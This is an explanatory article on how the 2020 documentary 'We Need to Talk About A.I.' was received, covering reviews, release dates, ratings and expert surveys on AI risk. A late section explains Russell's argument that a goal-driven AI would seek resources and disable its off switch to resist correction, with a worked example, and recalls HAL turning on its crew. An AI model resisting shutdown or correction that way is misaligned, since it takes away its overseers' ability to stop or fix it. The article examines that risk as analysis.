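# How Leanne Pooley's documentary "We Need to Talk About A.I." was received

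## The film and its digital release in 2020

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* is a 2020 New Zealand documentary about whether machines at least as capable as people would help humanity or endanger it. Leanne Pooley wrote and directed it, the American actor Keir Dullea narrates it, and Universal released it for rental and purchase online. The few known responses to the film are two full reviews, an extract from a third and some viewer comments.

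Pooley is a Canadian who moved to New Zealand in the mid-1980s. Her best-known film, *The Topp Twins: Untouchable Girls* (2009), is about twin sisters who perform as a singing comedy duo. It won the audience prize for documentaries at the Toronto festival and earned nearly $2 million at the New Zealand box office. She then made *Beyond the Edge* (2013), a 3D film about the 1953 ascent of Everest. Her other feature of 2020, *The Girl on the Bridge*, follows Jazz Thornton, a suicide survivor who campaigns on teenage suicide.

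Matthew Metcalfe produced *We Need to Talk About A.I.* for GFC Films (General Film Corporation), and Rotten Tomatoes lists Westmark Productions as a second company. The New Zealand Film Commission, the state film agency, backed the film. An earlier version of the commission's listing shows that the production also used the country's screen production grant, a rebate on money that filmmakers spend there. GFC seems to have made the film and Universal to have sold it. The Danish Film Institute credits Universal Pictures as the production company, but the copyright notice on the film's Universal Pictures at Home page names GFC (AI) Limited and a British company, The Singularity Doc UK Limited.

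### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Pooley's subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence goes further and far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The film's publicity switches between the two. On the film page kept by Pooley's company, Spacific, the threat in the first paragraph is a "Super Intelligence" and the subject in the second is AGI. A machine that only matched people would be much less dangerous than one that far surpassed them, and the argument for alarm depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

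Greg Wheeler, who reviewed the film for the website The Review Geek, explains the singularity as the exact moment when AI overtakes human intellect. The term usually also means that machines will from then on improve themselves in ways humans can no longer predict. GFC's synopsis relies on this broader meaning when it describes computers that will soon design and program themselves, and will then create smarter AI "at an exponential pace" without human help.

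If a machine is good enough at programming to write a better version of itself, the new version should find the next improvement sooner, and so on. The weak step in this argument is the assumption that improvements would come sooner. Each one might be harder to find than the one before, and then progress would stay steady or slow down. Jeffrey Sanzel reviewed the film for TBR News Media, a group of local newspapers on Long Island, New York. According to him, Pooley's interviewees disagree on whether a machine can make itself smarter by programming itself, and on whether the change would be gradual or exponential.

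In Apple TV's synopsis of the film, experts "clash" over whether the promise of AI outweighs the "existential risk". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future.

### What Pooley put on screen

Dullea played Dave Bowman, the astronaut in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In that film, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew and refuses to let Bowman back aboard. Pooley uses HAL as the model of what people fear from AI, a computer that becomes sentient and stops obeying. Dullea therefore appears on screen as well as in voiceover, walking through crowded streets and returning in the final shots. He mentions Kubrick's film so often that Wheeler felt at times like the target of an advertisement for it.

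Pooley combines the narration with interviews, graphics, dozens of news clips and nearly a century of science-fiction cinema, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *The Terminator*. Wheeler noticed a lot of Fox News among the clips, with some reports from elsewhere in the world. Sean Donnelly, who records as SJD, composed the music, which Catriona Campbell, a Scottish specialist in human-computer interaction, describes as "half menacing, half upbeat". Her review survives as an extract on NZ On Screen, an online archive of New Zealand film and television. Sanzel found the pace breakneck, with the film jumping from one opinion to its opposite.

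The interviewees complain repeatedly that Hollywood has "hijacked" the discussion of AI, so that most people think first of machines rebelling. According to Sanzel, nearly all of them agree on this early in the film but later disagree about the danger. Pooley also shows how AI was already being used at the time in robotic surgery, farming, chess, and Facebook's software for spotting users at risk of suicide.

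Pooley returns throughout the film to BabyX, a computer simulation of a responsive infant. Its creator, Mark Sagar, won two Academy Awards for technical work on animated faces in films such as *Avatar* and *King Kong*, and in 2016 launched the company Soul Machines, based on the BabyX technology. *An Interview with Dr. Mark Sagar*, by Jake Lee, describes BabyX as an AI with a biological model behind it, meant to mimic a baby's physiology, cognition and emotion. In the film people teach it, and it appears to learn. Sanzel thought it "both fascinating and chilling", and Wheeler wanted more of it. Pooley may keep cutting back to it because most of the film's other material is people talking about machines that do not exist. But BabyX's convincing face is poor evidence of a mind, since it was built by someone who made faces for films. Viewers would have much the same sense that something is looking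 back whether or not the software understood anything.

In a long passage, Pooley approaches self-driving cars through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A similar choice might arise when a car cannot avoid a crash, and an engineer has to decide in advance what the car should do. *Universal Pictures Documentary* (2020), a short notice by interviewee Steve Omohundro, links to a clip of him from this passage.

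Sanzel takes from the passage that a machine would have to be conscious to make such a decision. If that is the film's own argument, it is a bad one, because a car can follow a rule for braking and swerving without being conscious. The hard part is getting people to agree on the rule. Still, the claim leads into the next topic, whether a machine could be conscious or have a conscience when nobody can say precisely what consciousness is. Pooley then turns to the rights of machines. If a conscious machine is possible, making one to serve people might be a form of slavery, which raises the question of whether it could refuse. Pooley raises this question most bluntly in a short segment on sex robots, paired with a clip from *Metropolis*.

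The film touches on people merging with machines. One speaker argues that people already keep part of their minds on their phones. Sanzel does not name the speaker, but the cast includes the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind.

Most of the closing argument is about control. The interviewees fear that companies such as Google and Microsoft would use AGI out of greed, and that armed forces would use it to kill. Pooley inserts a quick montage of demagogues here. The interviewees say that reaching AGI safely matters more than reaching it first, that there may be only one chance to get it right, and that whoever leads the field must act like a good parent. They hope for regulation but doubt it will come. The last line is "What do we want the role of humans to be?"

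### The interviewees

Cinema Clock has the longest cast list for the film, with 21 names besides Dullea's. It leaves out the film director James Cameron, whom both Universal and the television company DIRECTV include, so the total besides Dullea is at least 22. The film runs 86 minutes, so each of them gets less than four minutes on average, even before subtracting time for narration, clips and BabyX.

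Several work on AI or robotics at universities. Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rodney Brooks made a career in robotics. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Mary Cummings ran a laboratory at Duke University that studied how people and autonomous machines work together, and Roman Yampolskiy studies the safety of advanced AI at the University of Louisville. Others come from business. Louis Rosenberg heads Unanimous A.I., and Bryan Johnson founded Kernel, which makes devices that measure brain activity. Sam Harris is a neuroscientist and philosopher with a popular podcast.

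Universal's synopsis places Cameron first among "the world's leading authorities on A.I.", although he directed *The Terminator*, which Sanzel gives as the example of how Hollywood distorts the subject.

It is hard to establish which of the film's participants take which side. Wheeler describes "incredulous scientists" who dismiss the idea of AI killing humanity as science fiction, and others in the field who think that dismissal is itself dangerous, but neither Wheeler nor Sanzel names anyone on either side. For Yampolskiy, there is good evidence from outside the film. In the University of Louisville's *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity* (2024), Yampolskiy says that nobody can control a superintelligence and that the probability of immense harm is high. That interview came four years after the film, but Yampolskiy had been publishing on AI safety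 since 2011, so a sharp change of mind in between is unlikely. The reviews and listings don't provide similar evidence for classing the others as optimists or pessimists.

### Release dates and running times

The film came out online in the spring of 2020, on different dates in different countries. The earliest well-documented date is 6 April, when Universal Sony Pictures Nordic released it online in Denmark, according to the Danish Film Institute. Movie Land, a small website whose data seem to come from the volunteer-edited Movie Database, gives 20 April for New Zealand. AllMovie gives 22 April, but it also lists the film as American, which casts doubt on its accuracy. Rotten Tomatoes gives 15 May as the streaming date, and Omohundro gives 18 May for the American release. A mid-May release fits the little that was written at the time, including Wheeler's review on 21 May and Campbell's on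 18 June.

Two other dates are probably wrong. Movies Anywhere, a service that gathers a customer's digital purchases in one place, gives 22 October 2019, but the same page carries a 2020 copyright notice. NBCUniversal's online store shows both 2019 and 2020. Universal may have planned an earlier release, or someone may have entered a placeholder date. NZ On Screen dates the film 2021, but its entry is for the one-minute trailer, and the same page quotes the two reviews from May and June 2020.

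The film's copyright notice on Apple TV goes back to 2017. If the producers began work then, some of the interviews may have been a few years old when the film became available to rent.

Sources also give different running times. Rotten Tomatoes, AllMovie, Apple TV and NBCUniversal list 86 minutes, the Danish Film Institute lists 83, and Universal Pictures at Home lists 92. The Danish figure may well describe the same cut, because films normally run at 24 frames a second and European television at 25, and an 86-minute film lasts just under 83 minutes at the faster rate. The difference in frame rate doesn't explain the 92-minute figure, which is more likely a mistake than a longer version, since NBCUniversal, Universal's parent company, lists 86 minutes in its own store.

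American viewers could rent the film in high definition for $3.99 or buy it for $14.99, according to AllMovie. Universal Pictures at Home lists twelve outlets for it, including Prime Video, Apple TV, YouTube and cable companies such as Xfinity and Cox.

No festival screening has turned up, and Flicks, a New Zealand guide to cinema and streaming, has no screening information for the film. By contrast, Pooley's earlier films *The Topp Twins* and *Beyond the Edge* did well with audiences at the Toronto festival, and *25 April*, her animated film about Gallipoli, premiered there in 2015. The pandemic is an obvious possible explanation, since by April 2020 it had closed cinemas in New Zealand, Denmark and most of the United States, and festivals were cancelling. But if the October 2019 date reflects a real plan for a digital release, Universal had chosen that route before the pandemic began.

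### The marketing and Pooley's aim

Universal's marketing appealed to fear. Its synopsis describes superintelligence as more likely every day and, if it arrives, "the single biggest threat to humanity that has ever existed". It says the film's experts explain why the world needs to talk about AI "before it's too late". The synopsis presents the danger as fact, although some scientists in the film think it is nonsense. A viewer who had read only the synopsis would have expected a warning and could have been surprised to find the experts disagreeing.

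Other sellers use gentler descriptions. Apple TV's emphasizes the disagreement among the experts. GFC, Movies Anywhere and NBCUniversal's store use the synopsis about computers that program themselves, which describes the film as an "insightful documentary" and doesn't mention a threat. The frightening version can't be blamed on the distributor, because NBCUniversal's store uses the mild text, while the Film Commission and Pooley's own company use the alarming one.

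Pooley gave a more modest account of the film in a podcast interview with the AI Asia Pacific Institute. She wanted to start the conversation early, however far off AGI might be. People who expect AGI in ten years and people who expect it in two centuries can share that aim, provided they think society will need a long time to decide what it wants. Unlike her aim, both synopses depend on timing. In Universal's version, superintelligence grows more likely by the day, and in GFC's milder one, computers will "soon" be able to design themselves.

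## Who reviewed the film and what they praised

The film's three known reviewers, Greg Wheeler, Jeffrey Sanzel and Catriona Campbell, all found much to like. Only Wheeler is known to have given it a score.

| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | The Review Geek, a review website | 21 May 2020 | 6.5 out of 10 | Balanced and thought-provoking, with reservations |
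| Sanzel | TBR News Media, local newspapers on Long Island | Undated, probably 2020 | None | Engaging, "a great place to start" |
| Campbell | Her own website | 18 June 2020 | None in the extract | Varied, and urgent without being gloomy |

### The reviewers

Wheeler, who reviewed the film for The Review Geek, writes for people who may know little about AI. He opens with news stories about Twitter bots that turned racist, computers that won at chess and *Jeopardy!*, and two AIs that created their own language. The last story is probably about a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other. The bots drifted into garbled English because the training didn't reward them for using proper English. Some newspapers made this sound like a secret code, and Wheeler repeats that version. His opinion that the film is balanced is useful as a viewer's impression,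 but he wasn't able to check the experts' claims.

Sanzel calls the film new and says it is streaming on demand, so he probably wrote soon after the American release in mid-May 2020. Most of his review retells the film's arguments, which makes it the fullest account of the film's content but leaves little room for evaluating it. He gives his opinion mainly in the first two paragraphs and in the last line, where he recommends the film.

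Campbell is the only one of the three known to work with computers professionally. Campbell's field, human-computer interaction, is the study of how people use machines and how to design machines for them. That is closer to Pooley's subject than general film reviewing is, but it doesn't make Campbell an authority on when AGI might arrive. The three-sentence extract on NZ On Screen is all about how Pooley put the film together, and includes no overall verdict or opinion on whether the experts were right.

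### Experts who disagree

Reviewers most often noted that Pooley lets her experts contradict one another. Wheeler thought the film was at its best when the experts "duel it out in separate interviews", and enjoyed the "lovely back and forth" over whether AI might kill humanity. Sanzel found that the film explores the problem "from all sides". Campbell credited Pooley with creating urgency "without going totally doomster on us".

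The editing creates the duel between the experts. Pooley interviewed them separately, and she and Tim Woodhouse, whom GFC credits as editor, could cut between the interviews to make a conversation. This suits newcomers, who learn within a few minutes that knowledgeable people disagree. It works less well as a debate, because a scientist who dismisses the danger never has to answer the colleague who appears next, and the most confident speaker may seem to win.

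Wheeler praises the film's balance, in the sense that it gives both sides a hearing. Balance can also mean representing each view in proportion to its support among researchers. If nine in ten researchers held one view, a film that split its time equally would give both sides a hearing but misrepresent opinion in the field. Neither Wheeler nor Sanzel compares the range of opinion in the film with the range among researchers.

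### An easy way into the subject

Much of the reviewers' praise amounts to saying that the film is accessible, though none of them uses that word. Pooley starts from films that most viewers know. Someone who has never heard of AGI has probably heard of the Terminator, and may well know HAL, so she can begin with a fear the viewer already has and then ask whether it is reasonable. Campbell found the science fiction clips "compelling".

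Campbell also writes that the mix of clips, interviews, graphics and news footage helps to build "a real sense of urgency", beyond the benefit that variety brings to any documentary. She doesn't explain how in the extract, but the news footage may make AI look like something already under way, while an interview alone would only offer a prediction. The quick cutting probably helps too. Sanzel thought the pace breakneck but still found the film "peripatetically engaging", meaning that it holds the attention as it wanders from topic to topic.

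Viewers don't seem to need any technical knowledge. Neither full review mentions an explanation of how an AI system learns or what happens inside one when it plays chess. The reviewers list questions anyone can have an opinion on: whether a robot could have rights, who would control an AGI, and what it means to be human. Sanzel adds another from the film, whether AI is going to do something for you or to you. This is a sensible way to interest a general audience, though viewers probably won't learn how the technology works.

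Wheeler and Sanzel were also taken with BabyX. Wheeler writes that its implications for the future are "massive", but doesn't say what they are.

Sanzel and Wheeler disagree about Keir Dullea. Sanzel thought him an appropriate host, enjoyed the "dry menace" of his narration, and compared him in the street scenes to a visitor from an alternate universe. Wheeler found the narration overdone. A biography of Dullea on the festival website of the American film channel Turner Classic Movies calls him "the perfect choice" because of his history with HAL. The channel was promoting Dullea and a screening of *2001* at the time, so its praise hardly counts as a third opinion.

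Sanzel recommends the film as a starting point. He says it raises far more questions than it tries to answer, which he supposes is "most likely" the point, and he thinks the urgency of the title is justified. Wheeler notices the same openness and is less forgiving of it, but he finds enough in the film to "whet your appetite". Both responses come close to Pooley's own aim of starting a conversation. Viewers who already follow the debate about AGI would have less reason to watch the film, and neither reviewer claims otherwise.

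### Viewers' ratings

Registered users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) gave the film 6.5 out of 10 from 389 votes, according to the streaming guide Yidio. Maimovie, a film recommendation website, lists the same IMDb score for 4 October 2024, along with 6.0 out of 10 from the Movie Database. On the streaming service Brew, the average is 3.5 out of 5 from 45 ratings. If Brew's scale starts at 1, as IMDb's does, that is equivalent to about 6.6 out of 10, close to the IMDb score.

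The small number of IMDb votes isn't the main problem with the film's score of 6.5. If the 389 voters were a random sample of the film's viewers, and their votes had a standard deviation of two points, the average for all viewers would very probably be within 0.2 points of 6.5, which is precise enough for most purposes.

But people who rent a documentary about AI tend to be interested in AI already, and those who choose to vote afterwards may have liked or disliked it more strongly than the rest. In a hypothetical audience of 1,000, of whom 389 voted, the average for everyone would be 5.6 if the other 611 would have given the film 5, and 7.1 if they would have given it 7.5. We can't tell from the score which is closer to the truth, and IMDb also weights votes by a formula it doesn't publish.

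An average of 6.5 could come from hundreds of mildly pleased viewers or from a mix of people who admired the film and people who hated it. Maimovie's figure dates from October 2024, when the film had been out for more than four years and ChatGPT had been released. Viewers who had used a chatbot by then may have judged the film's speculation differently from those who rented it in the first lockdown. Without the individual votes and their dates, there is no way to tell whether opinion of the film rose or fell.

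Maimovie also reports that 72% of people's reviews are positive, but it's unclear what the percentage is based on. The website counts 3,129 public reactions to the film, but its examples, which include "naturalist", "taboo topic" and "watching indispensably", look more like tags than reviews. Maimovie says its software learns people's tastes from social media, search keywords and similar data. The count is therefore not evidence that thousands of people reviewed the film.

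### Misleading summaries of the reviews

NZ On Screen quotes Wheeler accurately but selectively. The quotation begins with his description of the film as thought-provoking and balanced. It then skips several paragraphs, including his complaints about the narration and the news clips, and resumes where he praises the experts' duels. It ends before he says which topics needed more time, and it leaves out his score.

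NZ On Screen's editing also changes the meaning of one sentence. Wheeler wrote that where the film "thrives is when it lets its experts duel it out", which implies that it does less well elsewhere. The edited version drops that implication and says that the documentary thrives when the experts duel. The website marks its cuts with dots and brackets, and selecting praise is normal in film publicity. But a reader who saw only this page would think Wheeler admired the film, when he gave it a middling score. Campbell's praise also calls for caution, because the same website chose her three sentences and may have left out criticism.

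Yidio says the film has had "mostly positive reviews from critics and viewers" and cites its IMDb score as evidence, but IMDb scores come from users, not critics. Yidio doesn't name or quote any critics. Its software probably generates the sentence automatically from the score, without using critics' reviews. The claim is roughly true of the three known reviews, though that seems to be a coincidence.

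In 2026, six years after the film's release, its page on the review site Rotten Tomatoes had no critics' reviews, no viewer comments and no Tomatometer score, which is the percentage of collected critics' reviews that are favourable. An earlier version of the page had none of these either. Rotten Tomatoes counts only critics and publications it has approved, so others may have reviewed the film, but the empty page suggests that few established critics, if any, did.

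Maimovie lists the film at 0 out of 100 on both Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic, a website that averages critics' scores. These zeros probably come from software that treats a missing score as zero, rather than from bad reviews. At the top of the same page, there are dashes beside the IMDb score, where two other ratings would go.

Some websites publish recommendations that are easy to mistake for reviews. Filmelier, a streaming guide, calls the film "must-see" for fans of the subject, but it is answering the question of why anyone should watch it, which leaves little room for criticism. WatchRoster, a website with affiliate links to Amazon and eBay, praises the film's "measured" pacing, but Sanzel, who appears to have watched it closely, thought the opposite. WatchRoster also comments on the "practical effects", which are effects made physically in front of the camera, such as models and make-up.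 The film consists of interviews, clips and computer graphics, so whoever wrote the description may never have watched it.

### Silence in the press

Searches of New Zealand newspapers, film magazines and the technology press have found no review. The film guide Flicks lists the film's trailer and where to rent it, but has no review of its own. GFC quotes no reviews on its page for the film, although a producer would normally want to quote a good one. A short review could exist in an archive that search engines don't reach, but the searches would probably have found a long one in a large publication.

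RNZ, New Zealand's public radio network, reviewed another AI documentary that same season, so lack of interest in the subject can't be the whole explanation. Its review, *Machine* (24 June 2020), is about a film that tries to reassure viewers that robots won't be hunting them down anytime soon. The reviewer thinks people are more worried about machines making them redundant. Pooley's film had probably been available in New Zealand for about two months when the review appeared.

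Going straight to online rental may have hurt the film, because newspapers tend to plan their film pages around cinema openings. The timing was also bad. On 2 April 2020 Bauer Media closed its New Zealand magazines, including the *Listener*, a weekly that reviewed films and was one of the most likely to cover this one. If the local release date of 20 April is right, the film came out less than three weeks later.

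## Whether the film was alarmist or superficial

There are few reviews of the film, and the criticism in them comes from two reviewers who liked it. Wheeler thought parts of it were sensational and some of it was thin. Sanzel, who liked it more, called it "occasionally alarmist".

A film might deserve to be called alarmist because it sounds frightening, shuts out people who disagree, or describes more danger than experts believed in at the time. Each of these needs separate evidence, since a film's tone doesn't show whether its claims are exaggerated.

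### The tone

Wheeler objects mostly to the film's presentation. He describes Keir Dullea's narration as close to parody and says it "unnecessarily sensationalizes" subjects that were already interesting enough. He thinks the references to HAL and the Fox News clips made this worse. He says the narration borders on fear-mongering, but he thinks the other news reports help to restore the balance. He doesn't say what was in the Fox clips, and the choice of channel is weak evidence of sensationalism by itself, since a Fox report about a chess computer needn't be more frightening than another channel's.

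Sanzel doesn't say which passages he found alarmist. The most likely one is the montage of demagogues, which he calls unsubtle. His list of the questions the film raises also includes whether people face an apocalypse if the hopeful scenarios for AI don't come true. That wording is frightening because it leaves out any outcome in between.

Campbell disagreed, finding the film urgent but not gloomy, and Sanzel enjoyed the menace in Dullea's voice that Wheeler disliked. The menace may be partly a joke, because Dullea played the astronaut HAL locked out, but viewers who don't remember that will hear only his warnings about computers. The complaint about tone is still probably fair, since two of the three known reviewers complained of alarm or sensationalism, and Wheeler thought the narration drowned out good material.

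### Whether the sceptics got a hearing

At least three people on Cinema Clock's cast list had dismissed the danger in print before the film came out. Rodney Brooks called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) and thought such a machine was probably centuries away. Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote that predictions of computers waking up and turning on people were "simply not realistic" and wanted to leave robot uprisings to Hollywood screenwriters. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued against treating AI as an existential threat in the *New York Times* in 2017. Brooks (2017) praises that article in an essay on why predictions about AI go wrong.

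On the other side, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had written an article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek warning against complacency about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI and shares their worry, defended their position against Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

Pooley therefore interviewed serious people on both sides. No one has published a count of how many minutes each of them got on screen, and editing can cut a long interview to one dismissive sentence. But Wheeler heard scientists dismiss the danger as science-fiction nonsense, so the film did include their view.

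The ending is less balanced. By then, in Sanzel's account, the interviewees share a fear that people will misuse AI. Someone could share that fear and still think a machine takeover is a fantasy, but a viewer might easily mistake agreement about greedy companies and armies for agreement about a takeover. Pooley did include sceptics, so the fault would be in how she arranged the material.

### The danger and expert opinion

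The best evidence of expert opinion available in spring 2020 was a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded.

Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents spread their probabilities over five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median was 5% for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It was 10% for a bad outcome, 20% for a neutral one, 25% for a good one and 20% for an extremely good one. (Medians taken separately need not add up to 100%.)

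So the typical researcher's view supported a filmmaker in 2020 who treated extinction as a real possibility, but not one who treated it as the likely outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a later survey, conducted in late 2019, months before the film's release. The researchers surveyed put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and were notably optimistic about its effect on society. Pooley couldn't have used these results, but they are good evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

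Because "extremely bad" might cover disasters short of extinction, the survey's organisers have also asked directly since 2022 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues.

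The newest comparable figures come from a May and June 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered once for a world where AI has advanced slowly by 2030 and is only a capable assistant, and again for one where it has advanced rapidly by then and can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work.

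| Survey | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |
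| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median estimate in 2023 was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of losing control may have made disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked.

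The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of estimates from the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, but that probably doesn't explain the 5% median. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports the same median among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject.

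The 5% from 2016 and the 10% from 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that the estimated risk doubled. The later question counts catastrophes that fall far short of extinction, and leaves out a future in which people survive but lose power for good. Questions with a lower threshold for catastrophe produce even larger figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

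Universal's synopsis goes further than any of these surveys when it calls superintelligence, if it arrives, the greatest threat humanity has ever faced. Grace and colleagues didn't ask researchers to compare AI with other threats, but the Forecasting Research Institute did. Its median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if progress is slow. Even at 30%, AI could still be the largest single cause.

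The claim therefore seems easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2020, at least for the century ahead and assuming rapid progress. But the biggest threat can still be unlikely, and Universal didn't mention how likely the disaster was or that researchers gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. The marketing was alarmist by the standards of 2020. It is harder to call the film alarmist, since neither full review reports that Pooley gave a probability of disaster or endorsed the most worried speakers.

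Pooley's montage of demagogues may be crude, but it reflects a common worry. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. But 55% of those asked about other people's fears of AI attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research, which the film's repeated references to HAL are unlikely to correct.

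### The argument from badly specified goals

The fear that HAL represents in Pooley's film is of a sentient computer, but the best-known argument for worrying about superintelligence doesn't require sentience. Russell set it out in a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People give a machine a goal. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the goal leaves out something people care about.
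2. The machine is extremely good at finding actions that achieve the goal as written. If it can gain even a little by sacrificing something the goal leaves out, it will, and often completely. A machine told to maximise a factory's output, with no mention of pollution, would remove every filter that slowed production.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running and has more energy, money and computing power. The machine therefore has reason to seek these things as means to its task.
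4. People who notice the mistake will want to switch the machine off or change its goal. Judged by the goal it has now, either would be a failure, so it has reason to prevent both.

Suppose a machine would make 100 units of something if it ran undisturbed and none if people stopped it first, and there is a 20% chance that they will. On average, it would make 80 units. If it could disable its off switch by giving up one unit, it would make 99. A machine whose only goal is to make as many units as possible would therefore disable the switch, even if it didn't hate anyone or fear death.

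Russell puts the second step mathematically. When a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The argument would explain why Pooley's interviewees say there may be only one chance to get AGI right. If a machine resists correction, people can't repair its goal afterwards. Neither reviewer mentions the argument, so it isn't clear whether the film includes it. HAL would have been a good way to introduce it. In Kubrick's film, the computer turns on the astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it, and it says it does so because the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise.

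Brooks thinks a machine like this could never exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a brilliant machine that misunderstands its instructions. It is less effective against Russell, because understanding a harm is different from wanting to avoid it. Fraudsters may understand their victims' distress and still defraud them. Russell's machine could likewise know that people object and carry on, unless its goal gave their objections some weight.

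Brooks's better argument is that superintelligence won't arrive suddenly in a world that is otherwise like today's. He writes that annoying machines would come first, then belligerent ones, long before a murderous one, and that people would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way. He adds that new technology takes decades to spread through factories and other physical systems.

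If he is right, engineers will first meet badly specified goals in weak machines and learn to correct them. But a weak machine may accept correction only because it cannot resist, in which case success with weak machines would be little evidence that the same methods will work on strong ones.

Brooks and MIRI also disagree about what follows from AGI being far away. In 2014 Brooks told people to relax because human-level AI was probably centuries off. MIRI replied that people need to start on safety early if safe AGI will take longer to develop than AGI itself, for example if AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away. MIRI also pointed out that Brooks had said nobody can predict when AGI will come, but then made a confident prediction himself.

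Researchers in 2016 seem to have stood somewhere between the two. Grace and colleagues showed them an excerpt from Russell's argument, and 70% of those asked said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on that problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

### Progress since 2020

Some of the sceptics' claims about timing now look outdated. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and,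 if it did arrive by then, expected it in 2050.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. That shift weakens the argument that we can relax because AGI is centuries away. It does much less to show that AGI would be deadly, and the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

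People still disagreed about the danger of AI in late 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. A companion article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and that people who talk about "doom" don't all mean extinction.

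None of this can settle whether Pooley was fair in 2020, because fairness depends on what she could have known then. An event with a 5% chance fails to happen 19 times out of 20, so the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show that she exaggerated. A catastrophe also wouldn't show that Universal had good grounds for its synopsis when it published it.

### Whether the film was too shallow

Wheeler says the film covers merging with machines too briefly "to really get you thinking", and he wanted to see more of BabyX.

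Pooley had many subjects to cover in 86 minutes. Sanzel mentions at least a dozen, including a few that Wheeler doesn't, such as whether machines could be held accountable and whether they will ever feel emotions or respond to social cues. If Pooley had divided the time equally among twelve subjects, each would have had about seven minutes, including narration and film clips, so more time on merging with machines would have meant less on something else.

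Sanzel guesses that Pooley left so many questions open on purpose. That would partly defend the film, since an introduction should leave people with questions. Nobody can say exactly what consciousness is, so it was honest to leave that open. But the film could have explained why experts disagree about the danger. Covering Russell's argument and Brooks's reply would take only a few minutes and give a newcomer a way to judge between them.

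Sanzel's review is the best evidence of what an attentive viewer learned, and on this point it isn't encouraging. He writes that it all comes down to conscience and autonomy, and he thinks a self-driving car would have to be conscious to decide whom to save. Russell, who appears in the film, had written years earlier that the main concern was the quality of a machine's decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". Either Pooley didn't make this clear or Sanzel missed it.

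The film seems to have left him unsure about other things too. He writes that BabyX "appears to be learning", which suggests that the film didn't make clear to him whether it was. He also doesn't give either side's reasons in the dispute over self-improving machines. MIRI complained in 2015 that most people came away from the public debate knowing that Stephen Hawking found AI scary, but not why.

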